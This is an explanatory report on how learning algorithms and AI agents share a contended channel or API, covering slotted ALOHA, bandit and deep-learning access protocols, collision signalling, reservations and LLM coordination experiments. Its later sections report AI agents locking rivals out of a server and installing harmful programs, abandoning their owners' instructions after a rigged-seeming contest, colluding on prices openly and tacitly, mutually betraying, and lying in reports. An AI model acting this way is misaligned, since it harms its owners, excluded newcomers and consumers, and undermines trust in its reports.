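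The researchers compared four algorithms. *Softmax* keeps a score for each action, turns the scores into probabilities, and raises the score of an action that does better than the recent average. *EXP3* also picks actions with learned probabilities, and is designed for rewards that follow no fixed pattern. The other two are versions of *Thompson sampling*, which keeps a range of plausible values for each action, draws one value from each range, and picks the action with the higher draw. One version treats the reward as continuous, and the other treats it as one of three possible values.

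| Learner | Throughput | How the sharers divide it |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Close to 0.37 in large networks | Nearly equally |
| EXP3 | Close to 0.37 in large networks | Nearly equally |
| Thompson sampling, continuous | Up to 0.92 with 5 sharers, but below Softmax in large networks | A few get almost everything |
| Thompson sampling, discrete | Close to 1 at every size | One sharer can get almost everything |

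All four faced the same channel and rewards. Thompson sampling probably produces monopolies because its ranges narrow as evidence builds. A sharer with some early luck becomes nearly certain that sending will be rewarded, while the rest become nearly certain that it won't, and their resulting behavior makes both beliefs correct.

The Softmax learners didn't need to know how many others there were, and their fairness index stayed above 0.93. Their shares were less equal over short periods. With 20 sharers, the index took about 450 slots to reach 0.9. A rough calculation gives almost the same figure for 20 sharers each sending with probability 1/20, so the delay reflects chance more than any flaw in what they learned. Random transmission errors reduced throughput in proportion but didn't slow the learning.

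### Equilibrium or optimum

Throughput near 1/e can't show whether the Softmax and EXP3 learners found the best way to share an ALOHA channel or the equal equilibrium of the random-access game. Their rewards of 1, 0 and −1 are that game's payoffs when c = 1. With those payoffs, the equilibrium is close to the ALOHA optimum. For ten sharers, throughput is 0.371 at the equilibrium and 0.387 at the optimum, and for 20 it is 0.358 and 0.377.

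If ten sharers all send with probability 0.1, the ALOHA optimum, 61% of attempts collide and each sharer loses an average of 0.023 points per slot, so it would do better by never sending. Learners that respond only to their own rewards should therefore lower their sending probability to the equilibrium value of about 0.074.

Changing the collision penalty would distinguish between the two explanations. If the penalty were 0.1 instead of 1, ten learners at the equilibrium would send more often, and their throughput would fall to about 0.21. If the learners had found the ALOHA optimum instead, their throughput would stay near 0.39.

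The researchers' tuning also favoured an ALOHA-like result. They chose each algorithm's settings for high throughput and fairness on networks of 5 and 20 sharers, then used those settings throughout. Neither an agent calling an API nor its developer can see the whole network in this way. But tuning can't fully explain the result, because the Thompson samplers still produced monopolies after the same tuning.

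### Learning a timetable

Learners can beat 1/e without a monopoly if they learn *which* slots to use instead of how often to send. ALOHA-Q, a protocol for wireless sensors, divides time into repeating cycles with a fixed number of slots. Each sharer keeps an estimate for every slot and sends in the one with the highest. *Application of reinforcement learning to medium access control for wireless sensor networks* (Chu, Kosunalp and colleagues, 2015) describes the result as a move from random access to perfect scheduling.

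*Use of Q-Learning Approaches for Practical Medium Access Control* (Kosunalp, Chu and colleagues, 2016) explains the same update as the example above, with α = 0.1 and rewards of 1 for success and −1 for failure. If a slot keeps working, its estimate rises to 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 and so on, approaching 1. If it fails after one success, its estimate drops from 0.1 to −0.01, and the sharer tries another slot. Once every sharer has its own slot, all transmissions succeed and no sharer needs to move.

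If the cycle has exactly as many slots as sharers, throughput reaches 1 and everyone gets an equal share. If the cycle is too long, some slots always stay empty. If it is too short, some sharers have no slot of their own and keep colliding with the rest. In one simulation, 15 sharers with a 10-slot cycle reached a throughput of only 0.6.

Senders can also lose a learned timetable faster than they build one. Starting from zero, a slot's estimate needs 22 successes in a row to pass 0.9, but seven failures in a row bring it from almost 1 to below zero, even if the slot has worked for millions of cycles. When Kosunalp and colleagues ran the protocol on real sensors, one sensor model often failed to send acknowledgements. The senders treated these deliveries as collisions and abandoned good slots. An AI agent could make the same mistake if a call succeeded but the response got lost.

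The same researchers added new sensors to a running network. Throughput dropped considerably, then recovered as preset timers lengthened the cycle to 45 and then 50 slots. The researchers conceded that timers wouldn't work in practice, because nobody knows in advance when new sensors will join.

Even a fixed group can take a long time to form a timetable. Dester (2026) analysed a simpler rule in *Collision-Free Schedule Acquisition through Slotted ALOHA*. A sharer sends at random until it succeeds once, then sends at the same position in every later cycle, even after a collision. Keeping the position is safe because no two sharers can claim the same one, so any collision must involve a sharer that is still searching.

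The table gives rough times from Dester's formulas for 100 sharers, each sending with probability 0.01 per slot while it searches.

| Slots in the cycle | Average slots until everyone has a place | Throughput afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17,000 | 1 |
| 110 | 3,300 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 0.5 |

With no spare slots, the last agent to settle has to find the one free position in the cycle. It tries that position about once in 100 cycles, so this step alone takes about 10,000 slots on average. The total time also varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 63% of the average. A few spare slots save most of this time and leave little capacity unused.

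Dester assumes a fixed, known number of sharers that always have something to send. ALOHA-Q also handles bursty demand poorly, because a sharer learns about a slot only by using it. In simulations where the sharers together produced 0.3 packets per slot, ALOHA-Q delivered only 0.25, even with the right cycle length.

### Deep learners that share nothing

Early deep-learning methods for channel access gave up some of ALOHA's independence or fairness. Many trained their neural networks centrally, on data collected from every device. *The Story of 1/e* (2022) used reinforcement learning to exceed 1/e for packets with deadlines by reducing competition among active stations. DLMA, a widely cited method from 2019, could learn without a controller if its only aim was throughput. In later tests, however, a few stations took most of the channel, and throughput fell to zero with 20 or more stations.

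Those tests come from *KISS* (Wojnar, Rusek and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether deep learners could share a channel without central training, knowledge of N or any exchange of information, even during training. Each sharer trains its own small neural network from scratch while it uses the channel. In each slot a sharer either sends or listens, based on what it did and observed in the last ten slots. Since a listening sharer can tell an empty slot from a success or a collision, it has more information than a bandit does.

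As in the bandits' reward, a success earns 1 point and a collision loses 1. A sharer with a packet waiting also starts to lose points after about 25 slots without sending. A sharer with nothing to send earns half a point for staying silent and loses half a point if it sends anyway.

With 15 sharers, KISS reached a throughput of about 0.4 with nearly equal shares, compared with less than 0.3 for an exponential backoff rule. The learned request probability stayed close to 1/N as the number of sharers, N, varied, although no sharer was given N. When sharers joined or left one at a time, throughput dipped briefly and then recovered. KISS also delivered nearly all packets when demand was 0.3 packets per slot.

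This is better evidence than the bandits' throughput that learners can find the ALOHA optimum, because the request probability itself matches. With the collision penalty equal to the success reward, the basic game would give a request probability about 30% below 1/N in large networks. The penalty for waiting may close this gap by giving sharers a reason to send more often.

Wojnar and colleagues then removed parts of the reward and trained the sharers again.

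| Reward | Throughput | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | About 0.35 with 35 sharers | High |
| No penalty for collisions | Almost zero with 25 or more sharers | Below 0.2 at every size |
| No penalty for waiting | About 0.85 with 35 sharers | Below 0.1 with 30 or more sharers |

Without the collision penalty, the agents sent far too often, as the random-access game predicts when the penalty for failure is small. Without the waiting penalty, most agents could stay silent forever without losing reward, and a few took over the channel. The complete reward produces behavior similar to slotted ALOHA because the researchers penalized both collisions and waiting.

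Removing both the reward for silence and the penalty for transmitting without a packet raised throughput at light load from 0.10 to 0.18, although the agents' packets could fill at most a tenth of the slots. The extra transmissions counted as successes were presumably empty. A count of served API calls could likewise overstate useful work by including pointless calls.

Forcing the sharers to listen before sending also lowered throughput. Each transmission in this simulation lasts one slot, so it is over before a sharer can act on hearing it. In CSMA terms, *a* is about 1, which is far too high for sensing to help.

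### Learners that share their rewards

A little shared information can raise learners' throughput well above 1/e while keeping their shares fairly equal. *Consensus-based Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Random Access Network Optimization* (Oh, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated four Wi-Fi devices that each trained two neural networks, one to choose actions and one to estimate how well things were going. Neighbouring devices exchanged only their latest rewards, a single number each, and averaged them over three rounds of messages, so each device learned to improve the group's result instead of its own.

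The reward fell as a device's queue grew and as the time since its last success increased. Every device heard the receiver's acknowledgements, so it could work out how long the others had been waiting. This is more than ALOHA's senders know about one another, and it is enough for the devices to agree on whose turn comes next.

| Method | Throughput (Mbps) | Gap between best and worst device |
|---|---|---|
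| Fixed request probability of 1/4 | 39.8 | 64% |
| Window that doubles after collisions | 45.6 | 77% |
| Fixed window of 16 | 50.0 | 59% |
| Learning with shared rewards | 57.7 | 14% |
| Learning with central training | 58.1 | 14% |

Sharing one number worked as well as collecting all the devices' observations, actions and rewards in one place. For the first 200 of 1,200 training episodes, the devices mainly learned to send less often. Throughput barely changed for about the next 800 episodes, then rose steeply when they found a deterministic policy that avoided collisions. If training had stopped halfway, the devices would have appeared to have learned a form of random access.

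The experiment was small, with only four devices, and all of them reported their rewards honestly. The method depends on this, because a device that reported false rewards could mislead its neighbours. Agents from rival developers would have a reason to report falsely.

Oh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model-Aided Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Random Access Network Optimization*, added learning before deployment. They trained a model without rewards on more than 100,000 samples of network activity to predict what would happen next. Each device then used a frozen copy of this model to help judge its situation, and trained only its remaining parts while exchanging rewards with its neighbours as before. Devices also needed occasional reports of one another's signal quality.

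With four devices, the pretrained version came within 5% of its final performance in 104 to 159 seconds, depending on the task, compared with 335 to 380 seconds for learning from scratch. With eight devices, it was also two to three and a half times as fast. The final results were broadly similar, although on one four-device task the pretrained version's average rate was 11% lower.

### How the algorithm and the reward select the outcome

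The 2026 experiment by Oh and colleagues also shows how much the outcome depends on the reward. With the same four devices and the same algorithm, a reward for equal data rates gave the slowest device 6.1 Mbps and the fastest 11.6 Mbps. A reward for the highest total rate, with a guaranteed minimum for each device, gave the slowest 3.9 Mbps and the fastest 43.9 Mbps. Both results are roughly what the researchers designed the rewards to produce, so neither is a failure to learn.

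Slotted ALOHA therefore describes one state in which learners can settle. They can also settle into taking turns on a fixed schedule, leaving the resource to a single agent, or jamming it. *Stochastic Loss Aversion for Random Medium Access* (2012) found that users who gradually adjust their request probabilities in their own interest can reach several equilibria, including a stable deadlock in which everyone always sends.

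Better learning doesn't necessarily lead to a better equilibrium. Many learning algorithms are designed to do as well as the best single action would have done in hindsight. *Decentralized Spatial Reuse Optimization in Wi-Fi* (2026) points out that such algorithms typically reach Nash equilibria, which are often inefficient when transmissions interfere. The paper therefore uses a different learning rule for Wi-Fi devices that choose their transmission power and sensitivity to other signals.

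N and the capacity are therefore not enough to predict how learning agents will share a tool. The ALOHA formula is a reasonable guess for agents that choose only how often to call, keep some randomness in their choices, and lose about as much from a failed call as they gain from a successful one. If any of these conditions fails, throughput could be close to 1 or close to 0.

The type of service also matters. All of these learners trained on channels where overlapping transmissions destroy one another. At a refusing server with a capacity of 1, ten agents with the rewards used by Szczech and colleagues would have an equal equilibrium with a throughput of 0.84 instead of 0.37. None of the experiments here tests whether bandits would reach that equilibrium.

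### Mixed learners and language models

In most of these experiments, every agent used the same algorithm with the same settings. Agents from ten developers probably wouldn't, and mixed groups could behave very differently. Suppose nine bandits share the tool with an agent that calls in every slot and never learns. A bandit loses a point whenever it calls, because the call always collides, so all nine should learn to stay silent. The persistent caller's success rate could then eventually approach 100% of slots, compared with 38.7% against nine agents with a fixed p of 0.1. By this reasoning, agents that learn are easier to exploit than agents that keep calling at a fixed rate.

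Szczech and colleagues list mixed populations, changing numbers of sharers and uneven demand as open problems for their bandits. KISS handles the last two in simulation, but only with sharers that all learn the same way. Wojnar and colleagues present it as a tool for studying what learners discover, not as a protocol to deploy.

Learning by trial and error may also be too slow for many agents. If a slot is as long as a 30-second model call, 30,000 slots take more than ten days. At a request probability between 0.074 and 0.1, each of ten agents would make 2,200 to 3,000 calls, and at least half would fail. With half-second tool calls, 30,000 slots would take about four hours, which is more practical if the number of agents stays the same for that long.

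A developer could shorten the process by training a learner in simulation first, as Oh and colleagues did with part of theirs. A few lines of retry code could then store the bandit's estimates. But if that code came with a popular software library, its settings would in effect determine how thousands of agents shared a service. The library's developers would then be choosing between equal shares and a monopoly, perhaps without realising it.

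Language models that learn only by reading their recent history remain the least understood case. Mori and Johnson's runs were far too short to compare with a bandit's 30,000 slots. A useful experiment would put dozens of language-model agents on one rate-limited service for thousands of calls, vary the penalty for a failed request, and record each agent's request probability and the total throughput. It would show whether the agents' behavior settles, and whether a higher penalty changes their request probabilities in the direction the random-access game predicts.

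## Agents that can communicate

Bandits can need thousands of slots to settle into a pattern, largely because they can't communicate. AI agents often can, so ten agents that read the same message board could agree on a timetable in a few minutes. The ALOHA formula would then no longer apply to them.

Agents can coordinate with or without written messages. A common clock requires no contact between agents, and shared random numbers require only that every agent reads them from the same source. Agents can also signal by colliding on purpose when they use the resource, but this requires an agreed code and uses up capacity. Written messages require a channel that every agent reads. An elected scheduler requires the most, since every agent has to obey it.

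### A clock and shared random numbers

A shared clock doubles the maximum throughput of random access on a radio channel. If each agent also has its own number, the agents can use the clock to take turns on a fixed timetable. But agents often miss their turns because a tool is slow or the operating system has paused them.

Bender, Farach-Colton and colleagues (2026) analysed an extreme version of this problem in *Contention Resolution Against an Adversarial Scheduler*. Each of n sharers has one packet to send, and in every slot an adversary decides which of them are awake. A sleeping sharer can neither send nor hear. A protocol's *efficiency* is n divided by the average number of slots it needs to deliver all the packets, not counting slots in which every sharer with an undelivered packet was asleep.

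With a common clock and shared random numbers, n sharers can reach an efficiency of order 1/log n, even if each learns only of its own successes. No protocol can do better, even if everyone knows exactly what happened in every earlier slot. With neither a clock nor shared random numbers, efficiency can't exceed order (log n)/n. For a million sharers, ignoring constant factors, that means about one success in 20 slots with both and at most one in 50,000 with neither.

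The protocol that reaches 1/log n is called Guess-A-Scale. In each slot, the sharers use their common random numbers to pick one request probability from the list 1, 1/2, 1/4, ..., down to about 1/n. Each sharer that is awake then sends with that probability, independently of the others. The list has about log n entries, and at least one always suits the number of sharers awake, so the sharers pick a good value about once every log n slots.

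For ten agents the list has four entries. The table gives the chance of a success in one slot.

| Agents awake | p = 1 | p = 1/2 | p = 1/4 | p = 1/8 | Average of the four | Fixed p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.469 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.422 | 0.287 | 0.271 | 0.243 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.188 | 0.376 | 0.143 | 0.387 |

Guessing helps when few agents are awake but hurts when all of them are. With ten agents, it improves the worst case only from 0.100 to 0.143. With a thousand, it improves the worst case from 0.001 to 0.036, because an agent that is awake alone with a fixed p of 1/1,000 rarely tries to use the resource.

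The agents have to share the guess but decide separately whether to send, because agents that copy the same decision to send always collide. If each agent picked its own value from the list, each would in effect send with a fixed probability of 0.469, and the chance of a success with all ten awake would drop from 0.143 to 0.016.

The proof that sharers do badly with neither a clock nor shared random numbers constructs an adversary that knows their protocol. The adversary calculates how many sharers would send, on average, at their next turn. If many would, it wakes them all at once and they collide. If few would, it wakes them one at a time, and nobody sends in most of those slots. A sharer without a clock can't tell in advance which case it is in. The theorems don't cover sharers that have only a clock or only shared random numbers.

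Ten real agents would probably do better than these limits, because no ordinary service wakes agents at the worst possible moments. The agents also have clocks accurate enough for half-second calls. Shared random numbers are harder to arrange, because all ten developers would have to choose the same source. The service could publish a fresh guess for every slot, but publishing the number of agents waiting would be more useful.

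### Signalling by collision

Agents that can't send messages can still communicate by colliding with one another. Researchers have studied this mostly with *multi-player bandits*, in which each player chooses one of several channels in every slot. The channels differ in quality, which the players have to learn, and players that choose the same channel get nothing. The players' *regret* is the difference between the total reward that the best fixed assignment of channels would have earned and the total they actually earned.

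Boursier and Perchet (2018), in *SIC-MMAB*, let players send one another their measurements through deliberate collisions:

1. Each player tries channels at random until it finds one without a collision, and stays there.
2. The players then move through the channels in a fixed pattern. The times at which they collide tell each player how many others there are and give it a rank.
3. When it is a player's turn to send, it moves to the receiver's channel to signal a 1 and stays on its own to signal a 0.

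A player needs three slots and causes two collisions to send the number 5, which is 101 in binary. This adds little overhead because messages grow much more slowly than the periods of normal use between them. By the tenth round, each player tries every remaining channel 1,024 times and then reports each result in 11 bits.

The players' regret grew about as slowly as under central control, which contradicted lower bounds that other researchers had published. *Distributed Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits with Collision*, by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), further reduced the amount of communication, to order log log T, where T is the number of slots. According to *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022), having a leader gather all the measurements and tell the others which channels to use also helps.

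Boursier and Perchet regarded their method as a way of "hacking" the standard model. It works only if all players start at the same time, which they considered unrealistic, and they went on to study players that arrive at different times.

The method also assumes that players can recognise a collision. *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness* (Gan, 2026) removes that assumption. Without it, a player that earns nothing can't tell whether it collided or chose a worthless channel, and an adversary can block messages by making channels worthless.

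In Gan's scheme, each slot has a rule that turns the message into a yes-or-no answer. The sender joins the receiver's channel for one answer and stays off it for the other. If the receiver earns a reward, the sender must have stayed off, so the receiver knows the answer and has one equation about the message. It learns nothing from a slot without a reward. After enough rewarded slots, it can solve the equations for the message. The adversary can delay this by setting every channel's reward to zero, but the players lose nothing by waiting because no other choice would have earned a reward.

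Regret then grows roughly as the square root of the number of slots, T, as it does under central control. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues had conjectured in 2020 that it must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3). Over a million slots, regret at that rate would be 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring other factors. But Gan's players start with individual numbers, a shared clock and a public table of random schedules, and one of them acts as coordinator.

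At most AI services, collisions would be a poor way for agents to send each other messages. Suppose a collision stands for a 1. If two agents call a server that accepts one request and refuses the other, only the refused agent learns of the collision, so the receiver would miss the 1 whenever its own call was accepted. Calls from agents outside the group would also look like 1s. If the service charges for refused calls, the agents would have to pay to communicate this way.

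Agents can sometimes infer what they need from the quality of service instead of from messages. In *Distributed learning in congested environments with partial information*, Leshem, Krishnamurthy and Boyarski (2024) studied agents that exchange no messages and share a smaller number of servers, each of which divides its capacity equally among its current users. The agents first measure how well each server works for them. In the negotiation phase that follows, unsettled agents choose servers at random, and an agent is more likely to settle on a server that serves it well. Each agent then keeps the server it used most often towards the end of the negotiation. The process repeats, and the period of settled use doubles in length each time, so coordination takes up a shrinking share of the total time.

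An agent estimates how many others there are by comparing its average reward when everyone uses the first server with its average reward when each agent uses that server half the time. With N agents, the second average is 2(1 − 2^(−N)) times the first. This ratio is 1.75 for three agents, but 1.9980 for ten and 1.9990 for eleven, so a noisy service would make it very hard to tell ten agents from eleven. The agents also need a common clock and must all run the same program.

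### Spending a little contention on a reservation

Radio engineers found a simpler solution for long transmissions, which is to contend with short packets and use them to reserve time for the long ones. *Multiaccess Communication*, a chapter of Bertsekas and Gallager's textbook, gives the throughput of such a scheme. If sending the data takes one unit of time, a reservation packet takes v units, and a fraction R of reservation slots succeed, then

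throughput = 1 / (1 + v/R)

If senders make reservations by slotted ALOHA, R is at most 0.368. At that maximum, throughput is 0.97 when v is 0.01 and 0.79 when v is 0.1. Contention is still just as inefficient, but it takes up only a small part of the channel's time. Ethernet works in nearly the same way. Once the start of a packet has spread along the cable without a collision, every other station detects it and waits, so the start in effect reserves the cable for the rest of the packet.

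In another version, a sender that succeeds keeps its slot in every later cycle, as in Dester's timetable, but only until it has finished. This can be unfair to senders that find no free slot. A fairer variant gives each sender its own slot, which others may borrow when the owner isn't using it. The owner takes the slot back by sending in it. If that causes a collision, the borrowers must stay out of the slot in the next cycle.

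Bertsekas and Gallager describe several difficulties with reservations. Very busy senders can reserve so much time that nearly none is left for others. If each sender has a fixed slot for making reservations, adding a new sender is awkward. Reservations also take time to arrive, and the delay is long on a satellite link. To reduce this delay, senders can contend for unreserved slots, so that most packets go out immediately when traffic is light.

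AI agents would benefit most from reservations for long jobs. A booking that occupies a service for five milliseconds adds almost nothing to a 30-second model call. Negotiating in ordinary language could add much more. Anthropic observes that for agents "transmitting context is about as costly as acting on it". If agents negotiated by calling the same model service they wanted to share, v could be close to 1. With v = 1, the formula gives 0.27, which is worse than slotted ALOHA without reservations. Bookings should therefore be short and in a fixed format, which ordinary code can handle.

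### One round of messages or three

Language models don't always use a communication channel well. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested them on the dining philosophers problem, a classic puzzle about shared resources. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If every agent picks up one fork and waits for the other, nobody can eat. This is called a *deadlock*.

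When all five agents acted at once without exchanging messages, they deadlocked in 25% to 90% of runs, depending on which of five language models they used. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in 13% of runs, though the difference between them and the best model, GPT-5.2, could be due to chance. The researchers then tested the worst model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, under other conditions, with 20 or 30 runs for each condition.

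| Condition | Runs with a deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 90% | 0.146 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds | 0% | 0.557 |
| Five rounds | 5% | 0.532 |
| No messages, fixed rule for which fork to take first | 0% | 0.733 |
| No messages, advice to vary the timing at random | 0% | 0.275 |

One round of communication didn't help. Hasan and BusiReddyGari say this is because agents need more rounds to settle on different roles before they act. If five similar agents all announce that they will take the left fork, they learn that their plans conflict but still haven't agreed on who will do something different.

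Three rounds produced about four times as many meals but took four to five times as many model calls. If model calls were the scarce resource, the agents would have gained nothing by talking. The fixed rule did better with no extra calls. Under that rule, even-numbered agents took the right fork first and odd-numbered agents took the left, so each agent needed a number.

The advice on random timing resembles jitter. It also prevented deadlocks, but the agents ate about half as many meals as they did with three rounds of talk. Hasan and BusiReddyGari explain this result inconsistently. They describe the advice as waiting at random, but attribute the low number of meals to a rule that put one particular agent at a disadvantage.

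### Shared code

In a larger test of communication, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group had a forum and a shared store of code. Anthropic tracked how many of the agents' proposed changes became part of the main program, and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents.

Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often changed the same files in conflicting ways and then abandoned the changes. The share of changes they merged fell steeply as groups grew. In the groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and the Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but both groups completed few of them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and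 merged most of their changes.

All of these groups had a forum, so a communication channel wasn't enough. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Merging is also a limited measure of success, since every group produced a bad game.

Agents that keep to separate files are like radios that each have their own frequency. This removes contention without any need to agree on turns, but it works only if the resource can be divided, so it doesn't help ten agents that all need the same tool.

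When agents' tasks hardly depend on one another, the agents may gain little from communicating. Anthropic also had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the flaws the group found were in parts of the code that the separate agents weren't told to search. In the parts that both searched, they used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

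### A conflict over one server

Agents with incompatible instructions have more to agree on. In an Anthropic experiment, three agents were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language. With every model tested, the agents at first assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs with each model.

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never reached a settlement. The agents that reached a truce had worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions. They explained this in text files and in notes attached to their code, often apologised, removed the harmful programs they had installed, and asked a human to decide.

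More capable models weren't consistently more peaceful. In some runs, an agent based on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 locked the others out, then later let them back in and agreed to a truce. Each run used three copies of one model, so the results don't show how agents from different companies would treat one another.

Agents may settle a conflict in a way that doesn't suit their owners. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers abandoned their own instructions. The agent that had been assigned Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. A developer whose agent lost such a contest over a shared tool might reasonably feel that the agent had no right to concede.

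### When agreement becomes collusion

Agents can also use a channel against people outside the group. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where all paid the same wholesale price and each aimed to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

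A service that wants agents to coordinate their calls therefore can't assume they will coordinate only on timing. Agents that agree to take turns could also agree to keep newcomers out. In Huang and colleagues' simulated GPU queue, two agents did something similar by moving each other forward. Banning private messages may not prevent collusion if agents can watch one another's behaviour. At most APIs they can't, which makes both tacit collusion and turn-taking harder.

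### Broken promises and false reports

An agreement is useful only if agents keep it. In DPBench, agents that had three rounds of messages did what they had announced 76% of the time. That was enough to prevent deadlocks, but a timetable requires agents to be more reliable. If each of ten agents had a 76% chance of keeping to its announced slot, independently of the rest, all ten would do so only about 6% of the time.

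Agents may also break an agreement deliberately, and whether they gain from it depends on the resource. Suppose ten busy agents take turns, and one starts calling in every slot. On a radio channel, it collides with each of the other nine, so it still completes only one call per cycle unless the others give up. At a server that accepts one of two simultaneous calls at random, it wins its own slot and, on average, half of the other nine, or 5.5 slots out of ten. An agreement to take turns therefore needs more enforcement at such a server than on a radio channel.

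Agents that can communicate don't always show restraint. Anthropic's agents could communicate while playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does. They all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time.

Agents from other developers may also lie about how urgent their work is or whether a tool is busy. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent wasn't warned about this, but the reports overlapped enough that it could identify the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 remained about 85% accurate, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

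Too much scepticism also causes problems. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision they could get right only by combining facts held by different members. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on other models 17% to 36%. If only one agent knows that a tool is about to fail, it might not persuade the others to hold back.

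People handle such problems partly through reputation and courts, but Anthropic notes that agents lack both. For a shared API, the most practical substitute is again the service itself, which could check whether agents keep to their slots.

### Electing a scheduler

Agents that trust one another enough can use contention to choose a scheduler. If ten agents each send with probability 0.1 in each slot and the first to send alone becomes the scheduler, the election takes 2.6 slots on average. Every agent has to hear the result and accept it. The scheduler then replaces random access, so waiting times depend on how it runs the queue, and the ALOHA formula describes only the election.

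Cursor's engineers switched to central direction after agents with equal roles failed to coordinate through a shared file. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin reports that 20 agents slowed to the throughput of one to three because they spent most of their time waiting for the file's lock. The team then let agents read the file freely and rejected an update only if the file had changed since the agent read it. Lin found this more robust, but the agents still chose small, safe tasks and left the hard ones undone.

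In the final design, planners divide up the work, and workers carry out their tasks without communicating with one another. At its peak, the system made about 1,000 code changes an hour, with several hundred agents running at once. An agent that had to approve all the workers' changes became a bottleneck, so the team removed it. Lin accepted that workers would sometimes change the same file, because preventing every clash would have taken more effort than fixing clashes afterward.

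A scheduler can fail too, and recovery can then depend on contention. *Token ring* networks avoid contention by passing a token, which gives permission to send, from one station to the next. If noise destroys the token, a station that has waited too long sends anyway and issues a new one. If two stations do this at once, they collide and try again after random delays.

### Where contention remains

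Whether an agreement is worthwhile depends on how long it lasts. On a radio channel, ten busy agents complete at most 0.387 calls per slot with equal random access and one per slot with a timetable. If nobody can call during the negotiation, the timetable completes more calls overall once the whole period, including the negotiation, is more than about 1.6 times as long as the negotiation. A group that works together all day can easily meet this condition, but it may be impossible for agents that each make two calls and leave.

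When a server refuses excess calls, an agreement to take turns adds hardly any throughput, because ten agents that each call half the time already keep the server busy. Taking turns would mainly help the agents avoid refusals, which matters if each one wastes a lot of time or money, and prioritize urgent work.

The amount of communication also rises quickly with the size of the group. If every agent reads every other agent's message, one round takes 90 readings for ten agents and 6,320 for eighty. A scheduler avoids most of this reading, since each agent needs to communicate only with the scheduler.

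Agents with one owner can therefore usually avoid contention by taking numbered turns or using a central proxy such as HiveMind. Agents with different owners often have no common channel and nobody with the authority to appoint a scheduler. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on protocols. Such a forum might have helped the agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue, but its success would depend on the agents' instructions and the model's tendency to cooperate. The forum would also be a shared resource, and a thousand agents trying to post after the same outage could overload it.

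A new agent faces contention even when the others have agreed to take turns, because it has to get its first message through before anyone can give it a turn. Ten agents with a timetable could add an eleventh slot to each cycle and leave it open for newcomers. This slot would take up 9% of the capacity, and on a radio channel the slotted ALOHA formula would apply to it. If a parent agent started fifty sub-agents at once, all fifty would contend for that slot and need backoff to get in.
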